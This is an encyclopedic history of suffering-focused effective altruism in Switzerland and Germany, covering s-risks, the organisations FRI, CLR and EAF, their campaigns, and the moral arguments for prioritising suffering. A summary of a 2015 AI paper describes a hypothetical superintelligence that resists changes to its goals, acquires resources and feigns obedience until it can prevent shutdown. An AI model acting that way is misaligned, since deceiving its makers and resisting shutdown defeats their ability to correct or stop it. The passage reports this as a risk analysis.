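# Suffering-focused effective altruism in German-speaking countries and the s-risk agenda

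## What s-risks are and who began to work on them

Suffering-focused effective altruism is a strand of the effective altruism movement whose members put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness. In the German-speaking countries, it developed in the early 2010s among young philosophers and activists in Switzerland. Their research group worked in Basel and Berlin, then moved to London, and is now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In *About us*, CLR's staff name "the reduction of involuntary suffering" as their primary ethical focus and say they work on worst-case risks from advanced AI. These worst cases are s-risks, or suffering risks, which are possible futures with far more severe suffering than has ever existed on Earth.

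### Effective altruism, existential risk and AI

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good with limited money and time. One of their best-known arguments is a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone walks past a pond where a child is drowning and could safely wade in, but would ruin an expensive suit. Most people would not hesitate. In *Effective Altruism*, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung values the suit at 500 euros and argues that anyone who puts a child's life above 500 euros of luxury at the pond must, to be consistent, do the same when a charity asks for money. The Stiftung is a German humanist foundation, and the organisations in this history began in its Basel chapter. Where to give is then an empirical question. Researchers at evaluators such as GiveWell compare how much good charities do per unit of money,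 and they have found differences of several orders of magnitude. Malaria nets and deworming treatments for schoolchildren have ranked near the top. Many effective altruists also count animals. Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities, concluded that donors prevent the most suffering by opposing livestock farming.

Some effective altruists extend this reasoning to people who do not exist yet. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such a catastrophe could prevent an enormous number of future lives. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support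 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If most of those lives would be good, the loss would be vastly greater than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

Advanced AI became central to this thinking because it could either cause a catastrophe or prevent one. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some unrelated goal. It might also leave some people alive but run the future by values that everyone living today would consider worthless. But a well-designed one could prevent other catastrophes. Either way, it would make further technologies possible, including space colonisation, so its goals could shape events far beyond the Earth. When Bostrom wrote, this was a forecast about machines nobody knew how to build. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reported that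 OpenAI scores its models on how much they contribute to building improved successors. The leading developers are racing to automate that work completely, and experts see a severe risk that humans will lose control as a result.

### Fates worse than extinction

Sotala and Gloor, who both worked at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), as CLR was then called, argued that a civilisation, like a person, can meet a fate worse than death. Most writers on superintelligence had treated human extinction as the worst case. Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk as one "where an adverse outcome would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale", by which they mean vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far.

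Sotala and Gloor classified such outcomes using a grid from Bostrom, who had sorted risks by scope (how many individuals they affect) and severity (how bad the outcome is for each of them). One person's death has personal scope and extinction has global scope, but both have terminal severity. A chart that Bostrom published in 2013 included a further degree of severity, "hellish", but he gave no concrete example of it. Sotala and Gloor placed these outcomes in that category.

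| | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death | Extended torture, then death |

Extinction leaves a future with no value, while outcomes in the hellish column have negative value and are worse than an empty universe. The case for including that column rests on evidence that individuals can find some conditions worse than death. In one survey of severely ill hospital patients, a majority rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube, or being unable to leave bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that these answers are mostly predictions about conditions the patients had not experienced, so they also cite people who chose voluntary euthanasia after living with such a condition. Applying this evidence to a whole civilisation is reasoning by analogy, and Sotala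 and Gloor still have to show in the rest of their paper that something could cause such an outcome.

An outcome can be worse than extinction even if not everyone suffers. Sotala and Gloor show this with a deliberately crude count that scores a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and no life as 0. Four happy lives and six unhappy ones add up to −2, which is below the 0 of an empty world. They call any period in which the unhappy outnumber the happy a net suffering outcome. Someone might accept such a period for the sake of happier generations later. But if the unhappy still outnumber the happy across everyone who will ever live, the outcome is "pan-generational", and even classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, would want to avoid it under all circumstances.

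Their remaining category, the astronomical suffering outcome, can arise in a population so large that a small fraction of it, living in hellish conditions, suffers more than all the creatures in Earth's history combined. An s-risk can therefore be realised even in a mostly happy future, which makes the concept much broader than the word "hellscape" suggests.

### From Tomasik's essay to the Boston talk

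Concern about s-risks predates the term. Brian Tomasik, an American who worked as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013, had been posting essays on utilitarianism and suffering on his website since 2006. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) questioned the assumption, behind much of the work to prevent extinction, that survivors would carry humane values into space. Competition or a badly designed AI might displace human values, and even if people kept control, they might spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations whose inhabitants feel pain. In the current version of the text, he estimates a chance of about 70% that colonising space would cause more suffering than it reduces, without counting happiness. He thought suffering reducers should bargain with supporters of colonisation for safeguards rather than try to stop them, and should focus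 on making a spacefaring future more humane if it comes.

Tomasik wrote the first version of the essay in December 2011, made major changes in 2012 and 2013, and last updated it in July 2019, so parts of the current text may not reflect what he thought in 2011. By mid-2013 he was looking for colleagues. On 11 July, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, he opened a Facebook poll to name a new organisation for research on future suffering. He co-founded FRI that month and left Microsoft in October.

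The short form "s-risk" dates from September 2016, when David Althaus and Lukas Gloor published the article now available as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term" and mention that Bostrom had used the phrase "hyper-existential catastrophe". They object that the concept of existential risk groups an empty universe with a miserable one. They compare work against extinction to buying lottery tickets over all the futures that might follow survival. A few of those futures are utopias by almost anyone's standards, and some contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. The more a person cares about suffering relative to happiness, the less appealing this lottery becomes, and the more sense it makes to work on preventing the terrible futures.

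Althaus and Gloor at first defined s-risks by comparison with past suffering on Earth, as Sotala and Gloor did. In the version now online, edited in August 2019, the suffering must instead be significant relative to expected future suffering that people could do something about. In a civilisation of 10³⁵ people, severe suffering could be far rarer than it is now and still exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, so even a very good cosmic future might count as an s-risk under the old wording. Under the new wording, the event must make a noticeable difference to the total. Anthony DiGiovanni's later introduction for CLR, *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, quotes the revised definition but dates it 2016, so a reader who compares it with the 2017 papers can easily mistake the two definitions for one.

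Max Daniel of FRI introduced s-risks to newcomers in a talk at EA Global Boston, an effective altruism conference, in June 2017. The recording went online on 18 June and his notes two days later. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) opens with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man wants an uploaded human mind to serve as his virtual butler. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. The suffering of one victim is too small in scale to be an s-risk, but Daniel used the scene to show that artificial minds might suffer and that a person can inflict terrible suffering without wanting it for its own sake. He cited factory farming as a real example of the severity he meant.

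Daniel then argued that even if s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is not necessarily the best thing to do. "Worst" covers only scope and severity, he said, and a person choosing what to work on also has to ask how probable a risk is, whether anyone can reduce it, and how many people are already trying.

Daniel claimed that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, since they require only technology that people worried about AI were already considering. He gave no figure, and the comparison will persuade only people who already take AI extinction seriously. His toy example for the second question was clearer. Suppose engineers could guarantee that a superintelligent AI would shut down after 1,000 years. That would do little to prevent extinction, but it would end any long-lasting s-risk. Disaster shelters do roughly the reverse, making survival more likely without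 much changing the quality of the future. Daniel knew of no effective altruist organisation besides FRI with an explicit focus on s-risks.

Daniel's subtitle called s-risks "the worst existential risks", which does not quite fit what his colleagues had written. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, or one for every ten billion. They count it as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, because humanity has hardly fallen short of its potential. In a passage of his notes that he updated in 2019, Daniel allows for such cases and gives the example of a universe one quarter filled with suffering and three quarters with happiness. Whether that future "curtails" humanity's potential depends on whether one thinks the happiness can make up for the suffering, a moral disagreement that a tidier definition would not settle.

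### The organisations and their names

Newcomers often confuse the organisations, partly because the staff rename old work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* gives July 2013 as CLR's founding date, though nobody used that name until 2020. The dates below come from that record, from the Effective Altruism Foundation's accounts of itself and its predecessors, and, for the last row, from *Center for Reducing Suffering*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

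| Name | Dates | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| GBS Switzerland | Annual reports from 2013; inactive since November 2015 | Basel association, local chapter of the German Giordano Bruno Foundation |
| Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH) | Annual reports from 2013; ended 15 December 2015 | Second Basel association, which shared projects and costs with GBS Switzerland |
| Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), in German Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus | Took over from GBS Switzerland in November 2015; in liquidation since 16 December 2024; no longer active as of 2025 | Basel foundation, parent body of FRI and then of CLR |
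| Foundational Research Institute (FRI) | July 2013 to March 2020 | Research group, at first run by volunteers |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | Since 6 March 2020; independent of EAF since the end of 2021 | FRI under its new name, based in London |
| Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) | Since 2020 | Separate research group on s-risks, founded by Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding |

EAF is the most ambiguous of these names, because three legal bodies have used it. Two of them, the Basel foundation and a Berlin association, were inactive as of 2025. The third, a British charity that the Charity Commission registered on 7 July 2021, is now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR).

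The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) gave several reasons for changing its name that year. Its staff had come to see the name FRI as "confusing and grandiose", and British law protects the word "institute". People could easily mistake EAF for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the group had in any case handed off its German-speaking community building in 2018. The staff started from a list of more than 600 ideas for a new name. They left out "suffering" because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism, and used it in the tagline and mission statement instead. CRS, founded in the same year, put the word in its name. The two groups remain separate, though the EA Forum lists Tomasik as an adviser to both.

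An American software engineer wrote the founding essay, and the vocabulary of existential risk came from a philosopher who made his career at Oxford. But the people who turned the prevention of astronomical suffering into a research programme with paid staff and an office were mostly Swiss and German, and they started out in the local chapter of a humanist foundation. Their own papers and accounts show what they argued and built. It is harder to establish why this happened in Basel and Berlin, when effective altruists elsewhere were reading many of the same authors.

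## From a Swiss humanist association to an AI research institute

GBS Switzerland began as the Basel chapter of the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, a German foundation for secular humanists. Herbert Steffen and Michael Schmidt-Salomon founded the parent body in 2004, according to its *Impressum*. They named it after Giordano Bruno, the philosopher whom the Inquisition condemned as a heretic in 1600. According to its *Denkfabrik für Humanismus und Aufklärung* ("think tank for humanism and enlightenment"), the foundation aims to develop a humanist, rational and evidence-based alternative to traditional religious and political ideologies. It has about 12,000 supporting members and 50 regional and university groups.

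The foundation had ties to the ideas behind effective altruism. It had awarded a prize to Peter Singer, the philosopher known for the drowning child argument, and it ran the Great Ape Project, a campaign for basic rights for apes. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Effektiver Altruismus* describes effective altruism as originally a joint project of the German foundation and its Swiss chapter. The German foundation handed the project over completely to EAF at the end of 2017 and put any later donations for it towards the Great Ape Project.

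### The founders and the student groups

Adriano Mannino was the group's most public figure. He studied philosophy and law in Bern and Zurich, according to the Parmenides Foundation's *Adriano Mannino*. By 2015 he was co-president of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which later called him a co-founder and "the main creative mind behind many of our activities". Lucius Caviola, who researches the psychology of moral judgement, describes himself as co-founder and previous director. Lukas Gloor and Jonas Vollmer belonged to the same early circle, but their first roles are less clear. Gloor was a research associate at EAF by November 2015. A recruitment post from that autumn, part of the *Working At EA Organizations series* on the EA Forum, recommends "Jonas", presumably Vollmer, to volunteers who do not know where to start.

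They recruited at universities. In 2012 Caviola gave a talk at the University of St. Gallen on how to make a career count. He described the cognitive biases that keep people from reaching their goals, and argued that most people would want to have a positive impact if they thought about it. Groups in St. Gallen and Bern took the name THINK, short for The High Impact Network. Anthis recounts in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (2022) that he and Mark Lee started THINK in 2012 as the first network of student groups devoted specifically to the new movement. The network fell apart within a couple of years as the groups became more independent.

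In 2014, the Effective Altruism Foundation counted 11 talks and meetups in Bern, 9 in St. Gallen and 20 at the group "frei denken uni basel" ("thinking freely"). That year, GBS Switzerland held two three-day camps, helped organise the Denkfest conference, published around 70 blog posts and furnished an office.

According to the 2015 recruitment post, most employees had previously volunteered for EAF or GBS Switzerland, and the team already knew most of the job applicants. Leaders often did the paperwork themselves because they could not find reliable volunteers. So the people who later decided how much to spend on AI mostly came from a small circle of friends and acquaintances who had first met through a shared interest in poverty, animals and rationality. By 2018 or so, the circle had grown much wider. EAF had organised conferences in Basel in 2015 and in Berlin in 2016 and 2017, and Germany,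 Switzerland and Austria had more than 30 local groups.

### The founding of FRI

Brian Tomasik came to the group from the internet, where he had been a regular on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians that opened in 2008. Anthis lists him there alongside William MacAskill and Toby Ord, the Oxford philosophers who founded Giving What We Can, and counts the forum among four communities that merged into effective altruism between 2008 and 2012. GBS Schweiz's *Brian Tomasik* gives his subjects at Swarthmore College as computer science, mathematics, statistics and economics.

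There are two accounts of FRI's founding. On its projects page, the Effective Altruism Foundation writes "We founded the Center on Long-term Risk in 2013", using FRI's later name. EAF did not exist in 2013, so "we" must mean its predecessor in Basel. According to Timelines' chronology, Tomasik looked for a name that July, and FRI registered its web domain at the end of August. The accounts are compatible if Tomasik supplied the research agenda and the Swiss supplied an organisation, which would fit FRI's position in the following years. GBS Switzerland introduced Tomasik as FRI's director and, in February 2015, as "our researcher". In 2014 it booked the work under its own "research" heading, and by the autumn of 2015 the recruiters were describing FRI as EAF's "sister-organization".

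FRI was small and informal. The 2015 post advertised a job studying how AI might develop, forecasting other technologies and researching anything else about the far future that could help reduce suffering there. Applicants could demonstrate the necessary skills with a personal blog and ask Tomasik or Gloor for details. The job would preferably be done from Switzerland, but working from home was possible. FRI's researchers published on its own site and, from late 2014, on a blog called Crucial Considerations. FRI gained some outside recognition in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology, announced its first AI safety grants. Kaj Sotala, then at FRI, was among the recipients.

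The research still included animals. The radio-style interview in which GBS Switzerland called Tomasik its researcher was about whether people should help wild animals. EAF later ran a separate project, Wild Animal Suffering Research, whose staff looked for ways to reduce suffering in natural ecosystems. The project merged with another group in 2019 to form the Wild Animal Initiative.

### Poker players, voters and donors

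The group spent most of its effort in these years on other projects. In July 2014 it launched Raising for Effective Giving (REG) at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. REG's members were professional poker players who promised part of their winnings to the most cost-effective charities. About 50 had joined when the German foundation wrote about the project that year.

Poker players made a good audience because they think in expected values. Paying 100 dollars for a 30% chance at a pot of 400 is a sound decision because it returns 120 dollars on average, even though the player usually loses. REG's founders argued that players could apply this skill directly to donations by maximising the expected good. A player who accepts this reasoning will also accept a donation that probably achieves nothing, if it would do enough good in the unlikely event that it succeeds. Many of the players involved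 were German. Daniel Negreanu, one of the best-known players in the world, praised the consciousness of "The Germans" on Twitter and wrote that they were "starting something big with REG".

EAF reports on its projects page that REG has advised more than 500 donors and raised over $14 million since 2014 while spending little more than $500,000, or about $29 raised per dollar spent. Over $6 million went to fighting global poverty, over $3 million to animal welfare and over $3.5 million to preventing risks from emerging technologies. The donors included PokerStars, the largest online poker company, and Martin Jacobson, the 2014 poker world champion.

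The ratio probably overstates REG's effectiveness. EAF counts the $14 million as money "that would not have been donated otherwise" without explaining how it knows. It also divides by expenses alone, leaving out opportunity cost, meaning what the same people could have achieved elsewhere. For another of its projects, a ballot initiative on development aid in Zurich, EAF put the financial cost at roughly $25,000 and the opportunity cost at $190,000. If REG's opportunity cost were even half as large relative to its expenses, the ratio would drop to about 6, which would still be a very good return for a fundraiser.

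GBS Switzerland launched Sentience Politics, a political think tank for non-human animals, in 2013. The German foundation argued for it on the grounds that livestock farming causes suffering on a huge scale, with about 60 billion animals slaughtered a year, and that a political campaign has more leverage than one aimed at individual shoppers. Switzerland is an unusually good place to try this because citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote. The authorities often respond with a milder counterproposal, which can pass even when the original demand would have failed. The campaigners first asked public canteens to offer more vegetarian and vegan food. Later they demanded basic rights for primates and a national ban on factory farming.

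| Place | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Sustainable nutrition | Counterproposal passed with 60%, November 2017 |
| Basel | Sustainable nutrition | Rejected by 67%, March 2018 |
| Lucerne | Sustainable nutrition | Counterproposal passed with 60%, September 2018 |
| Berlin, Friedrichshain-Kreuzberg | Sustainable nutrition | District adopted a weaker version without a vote, around 2018 |
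| Canton of Basel-Stadt | Basic rights for primates | Rejected, 2022 |
| Switzerland | Ban on factory farming | Rejected, 2022 |

Voters passed none of these proposals in their original form. The successes were compromises on canteen food, and the two most ambitious demands lost. By then Sentience Politics had left EAF, becoming independent in 2017. Its research division became the Sentience Institute, which Anthis had joined EAF in 2016 to set up. The institute studies how advocates can get people to take the interests of more kinds of beings seriously.

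The Zurich aid initiative did better than any of the animal campaigns. EAF launched it in 2016 to demand that the city spend more on development cooperation and choose projects by their effectiveness. In November 2019, 70% of voters accepted a counterproposal that raises the budget from around $3 million to around $8 million a year and ties it to "the available scientific research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness". EAF estimates the present value of the additional aid at $20 million to $160 million. Even the low estimate is more than 90 times the total cost, including opportunity costs, but the wide range suggests that the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions.

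The group also helped donors give tax-deductibly to charities abroad. German and Swiss donors generally could not deduct gifts to American charities, so they gave to the Swiss organisation instead, deducted the gift at home, and had the organisation pass the money on to the charity they named. Between 2014 and late 2021 EAF raised over €19 million in this way from Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Some of this money may also be part of REG's total, since German poker players could use the service too. Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH), the sister association, obtained tax-deductible status slightly before GBS Switzerland, so some large early donors gave to EACH, and some of the staff had their contracts there.

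### The turn to research in the accounts

In 2013, the group that later became an AI research institute spent about 70% of its budget on grants to other organisations and about 25% on Sentience Politics. The remaining 5% covered everything else, including research. Donations from individuals made up 93% of the income, and membership fees made up the rest.

The figures for the next three years are more detailed. The table shows spending for 2014 and 2015 and income for 2016, all in Swiss francs. It leaves out grants passed on to other charities, which made up 62% of spending in 2014 and 65% in 2015.

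| Project | Spending 2014 | Spending 2015 | Income 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (FRI from 2015) | 29,204 (10%) | 72,261 (18%) | 566,579 (39%) |
| Raising for Effective Giving | 47,812 (16%) | 75,166 (19%) | 234,938 (16%) |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 (37%) | 112,431 (29%) | 256,877 (18%) |
| Movement building and outreach | 110,894 (37%) | 131,413 (34%) | 380,170 (26%) |

Research spending in 2015 was two and a half times its 2014 level, while spending on Sentience Politics hardly changed. The last two columns show an even larger increase for 2016, but they don't give a growth rate, because a project can receive money in one year and spend it in the next. The early figures may also understate the amount of research, because volunteers did some of it.

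In 2016, donors gave EAF 372,375 francs for particular projects, earmarking only 14% of it for FRI and 72% for REG and Sentience Politics together. Another 877,918 francs came with no conditions, and EAF gave almost exactly half of that, 438,622 francs, to FRI. It considered donors' interests, what the board judged most effective, and which projects could use more money. Donors who picked a project themselves thus mostly picked poker fundraising or animals, while research got its large share from money the board was free to allocate. Donors who cared about research may have trusted the board to support it and seen no need to earmark their gifts, but the leadership still made the decision.

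EAF's charter was broad enough to include AI research. The foundation's purpose is to improve the lives of as many sentient beings as possible by scientific methods. The charter lists, in no order of priority, evidence-based work against poverty, the reduction of animal suffering, international cooperation and stability, and a responsible approach to future technologies.

### The 2015 discussion paper on AI

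In November 2015, as it was taking over from GBS Switzerland, EAF published its first long statement on AI for a German-speaking public. Four of the six authors worked at EAF: Mannino, Gloor, David Althaus and Jonathan Erhardt. The others were Adrian Hutter, a physicist at the University of Basel, and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in Mainz who later sat on EAF's academic advisory board.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) start with the AI of their own day. They argue that self-driving cars and diagnostic software could save many lives, but that algorithms interacting at high speed can fail in unexpected ways. Their example is the American stock market crash of May 2010, when major shares lost over 90% of their value within minutes and then recovered. They warn that after a similar failure in a military system, things might not return to normal. They then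 discuss unemployment, superintelligence and, finally, machines that can suffer.

The paper argues throughout that a precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely disaster if enough is at stake. If a technology had, for example, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and a government would be wrong to ignore the risk because the disaster would probably not happen. This is the poker players' calculation applied to losses. The paper applies it first to automation. It admits that economists have wrongly predicted mass unemployment before, but replies that even a low probability of very great harm should count. It then turns to superintelligence and concludes that AI should be among the world's priorities if the paper's scenarios have a probability that is "perhaps low" but more than infinitesimal.

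In this form, the argument applies to any catastrophe that someone can imagine, since each has more than an infinitesimal chance of happening, and governments cannot give priority to all of them. Singling out AI requires evidence that the probability is substantial, that others are neglecting the problem, and that precautions would help.

They offer some evidence on probability and neglect. In a survey of the hundred most-cited AI experts, a majority thought that machines would probably reach human-level intelligence in the first half of this century. A superintelligence could have almost any goal, but nearly any goal would give it reasons to protect itself, resist changes to its aims and acquire resources. If it assigned no value to the welfare of sentient beings, it would cause death and suffering wherever that was useful. It would also see an attempt to switch it off coming and behave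 as its makers wanted until it could prevent one. The authors think it defensible to rate the long-term risks above those of global warming, and point out that they have received far less attention. On whether precautions would work, the paper has much less to offer than six proposals:

1. Promote a factual public debate about AI, so that people can drop their prejudices and concentrate on the most urgent safety questions.
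2. Update the law and oblige manufacturers to invest more in making their systems safe, predictable, transparent and hard to manipulate.
3. Find out whether existing welfare systems can cope with automation, and consider alternatives such as a basic income or a negative income tax.
4. Fund research on the risks of AI and how to prevent them.
5. Encourage international research collaboration, on the model of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to reduce the danger of an arms race.
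6. Put projects under the supervision of ethics committees if they develop or test self-improving, brain-like AI that will very probably be able to suffer.

The authors reject a ban on risky research because they say it would be impractical and would drive the work to countries with lower safety standards. They are far more confident about competition than about superintelligence itself, and write that economic and military incentives will almost certainly lead to a dangerous race.

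Their sixth proposal is the closest to FRI's work. The authors wanted committees for machines similar to those that already review experiments on animals. For example, they wrote that if researchers simulated a whole brain and it turned out to be conscious, it would be highly problematic to put it, and many copies of it, into depressive states to study depression. Such minds would at first have no rights, and nobody would represent their interests in politics. Because software is easy to copy, a small mistake about which computers can feel could affect an enormous population. In the worst case, they wrote, the number of victims and the amount of suffering would be astronomical and historically unprecedented. They also mentioned that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might cause more suffering than would ever have existed without it. They published this ten months before Althaus and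 Gloor's article introduced the term "s-risk".

The proposal is narrower than the reasoning behind it. In the summary, it covers brain-like systems that will suffer "with high probability". But the authors found experts agreeing only that machines could in principle be conscious, at least if their hardware had the same functional organisation as a brain. They therefore recommend caution and consider it at least conceivable that many complex computers of other kinds will be able to suffer. A committee bound by the summary's wording would never review those computers. The detailed recommendations at the end of the chapter are broader. They require oversight wherever consciousness is merely possible, include simulated creatures, and advise researchers to avoid or delay creating artificial beings that can suffer.

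Eight professors backed the paper's main points, among them AI specialists in Basel, Chemnitz and Bielefeld and a legal scholar in Würzburg who works on robots. The timing was good for publicity because the Digital-Manifest, a much-discussed German appeal about big data and democracy, came out at the same time. The book *Unsere digitale Zukunft* includes *Fukushima der künstlichen Intelligenz*, an interview with Metzinger about the AI paper.

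The paper's later influence is harder to judge. *Should we fear* (2018), published by STOA, the European Parliament's panel for assessing science and technology, recommends the paper as an introduction to the literature. It also repeats the paper's warning about a race to the bottom in safety standards and adds that international coordination is highly unlikely to succeed under current incentives. Metzinger, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote this text, so it is evidence that he took the argument to Brussels but only weak evidence that it persuaded anyone there.

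### Criticism from a journalist and a professor

Publicity also brought ridicule. EAF counted more than 150 media appearances between 2014 and 2019, and Mannino made the case for giving on German public radio and in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. *Vegane Kaffeefahrt* (Bozic, 2016), an article in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, described him speaking at a vegan summer festival on Berlin's Alexanderplatz. A *Kaffeefahrt* is a cheap coach trip on which salesmen pressure pensioners into buying things they do not need, and Bozic thought Mannino was exactly like a man selling electric blankets on one. He wrote that altruism turned out to mean giving something to Mannino's organisation.

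Mannino had told his audience that a person who eats vegan for a year saves 200 lives, while a person who donates 100 dollars a month for a year saves more than 10,000, because the money pays for leaflets and other publicity that persuade others to go vegan. Bozic reports the numbers as self-evidently absurd and does not examine them. At 200 lives a year, 10,000 lives equal 50 years of vegan eating, so Mannino was claiming that 1,200 dollars of publicity produces at least 50 such years, at no more than 24 dollars each. That is conceivable if leaflets change people's diets for long, but far too optimistic if most readers go back to eating meat after a month. Nothing in Bozic's report suggests that the audience heard any evidence on this point.

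The complaint about enrichment is weaker. Almost two thirds of what the Swiss organisations spent in 2014 and 2015 went to other charities. The organisations say that in 2014 the board followed every donor's wishes about which charities to fund.

Bozic also made fun of Mannino's preference for politics. Mannino had said that a campaign aimed at consumers must convince all of them, whereas in a democracy 51% can pass a law that binds everyone. Bozic thought this sounded like a plan to make the world vegan, in Mannino's words "first Berlin, then Germany and then the whole world". He pointed out that the petition for a vegan dish in every school and district canteen in Friedrichshain-Kreuzberg needed only 6,012 signatures, or 2% of the residents. But such a petition can lead to a vote, in which the residents could have rejected the proposal, and a vegan dish on the menu does not stop anyone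 from ordering something else.

Georg von Schnurbein, professor of foundation management at the University of Basel, worked a short distance from EAF's office and was a more thorough critic. His *Effektiver Altruismus als philosophische Ethik und soziale Bewegung* (2021) criticises the movement as a whole and calls it elitist. He argues that its career advice is for graduates and has little to offer a craftsman or a cleaner, and that its experts decide on everyone's behalf which causes deserve support, like an "altruistic dictator". He also accuses effective altruists of putting too much faith in numbers and ignoring the political causes of poverty. In his version of Singer's story, saving the boy from the pond is not enough, and somebody must also take the time to teach him to swim.

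His best example on numbers is deworming. In 2004 the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer found that cheap deworming tablets improved children's health and schooling in Kenya, and effective altruists then widely recommended such programmes. Later researchers could confirm the effects only partly or not at all, which von Schnurbein attributes to the original study's location, where worms were unusually common and aggressive. This criticism does apply to the German-speaking group. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's presentation of effective altruism told readers that 200 euros would protect several hundred children from worms, with "demonstrably" very positive effects on education and the economy, and that treated children later earned 23% more. Readers would not have learned from this that the result might depend on how common worms were.

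The charge about political causes fits the group badly. The Stiftung had argued that a donation to a campaigning organisation can do more than direct aid because such organisations tackle the political, social and economic causes of suffering, and Sentience Politics existed to change structures. Von Schnurbein describes the Zurich aid initiative and admits that its success "shows how convincing" effective altruism can be. He also thinks the movement favours projects with quick, measurable results. By 2016, however, the largest share of EAF's project income was going to research on suffering in the distant future, which nobody can measure. A critic starting from that fact would have asked instead whether the group was relying on numbers that were far too speculative.

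Some criticism came from within the movement. In a 2017 talk called "Against Naive Effective Altruism", Caviola warned that people who explicitly try to do the most good can end up neglecting personal relationships, making bad life decisions, harming themselves psychologically and, in the worst case, becoming fanatics. He put this down to the limits of human thinking and believed that people who know about the dangers can guard against them. Von Schnurbein, writing four years later, objected to the principles of effective altruism, whereas Caviola defended them and objected to applying them without reflection.

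### Mannino's resignation

Mannino had left EAF by the time of Caviola's talk or soon after it. In an undated announcement, EAF said only that its board had accepted his resignation as president and member "last week". Bozic still called him president in the issue of *Jungle World* for the first days of November 2016. In the announcement, EAF also thanked Mannino for his work "during the last four years", and it dates the start of its community building to 2012. He therefore most likely resigned in the winter of 2016 to 2017.

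The board gave three reasons: strategic differences between Mannino and the management, his wish to concentrate on research and writing, and the need to avoid conflicts of interest with new projects he planned to co-found. It described the parting as friendly and said that both sides still shared the goal of reducing the suffering of all sentient beings. It did not say what the strategic differences were. They may have concerned the growing weight of AI research, although Mannino is unlikely to have opposed the subject, since he was the first-named author of the AI paper. He later took a doctorate in Munich and wrote about triage, pandemics and the ethics of AI. One of his later essays, subtitled "Zählt die Anzahl?" ("Does the number count?"), is a critique of adding up benefits across people.

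## The moral case for putting suffering first

Between 2011 and 2014, Adriano Mannino and Lukas Gloor had long discussions about population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) credits these discussions with some of the ideas behind his theory of well-being. But he did not want the case for putting suffering first to depend on that theory. He and Mannino had already published a list of other positions that lead to the same priority, and he drew on it in his 2017 paper with Kaj Sotala. A reader can accept any one of them without the rest. The most extreme is that happiness has no value of its own, and the mildest is that the worst off should come first.

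### Popper's asymmetry

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, traces the idea mainly to some remarks by Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper saw "no symmetry between suffering and happiness". He wrote that a person who suffers appeals to us for help, but that we face no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He also denied that pleasure can outweigh pain, "especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". He wanted to replace the utilitarian aim of maximising happiness with the more modest aim of keeping avoidable suffering as low as possible for everyone. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* ("different versions of negative utilitarianism"), finds a second idea in the same notes, that moral demands become clearer when phrased as demands to remove an evil.

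Popper meant this as one of three principles for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart treated it as a complete test of right and wrong, under which the right act is always the one that leaves the least suffering. He named this view negative utilitarianism and argued that it would require people to destroy the world. Popper replied that such a test probably did have that consequence, but that he had never proposed one.

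Ord points out that the suffering man in Popper's example is also worse off than the man who is doing well, so a reader may want to help him for that reason, whether the help relieves suffering or adds happiness. To separate this motive from a concern for suffering itself, Ord suggests imagining a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and bringing some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who prefers the second option, or hesitates, is at least partly a prioritarian, meaning a person who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

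Sotala and Gloor include prioritarianism among the suffering-focused views. A prioritarian who considers every mind in the universe and gives strong enough priority to the worst off will direct nearly all effort to minds in hellish conditions. They add that future technology may create minds that are worse off than any brain can be today. Prioritarianism is useful to the case for putting suffering first because it has far more defenders among philosophers than negative utilitarianism does. But a prioritarian also counts happiness as a good, so a large enough benefit to people who are already well off can justify some suffering elsewhere.

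### From strict to weighted views

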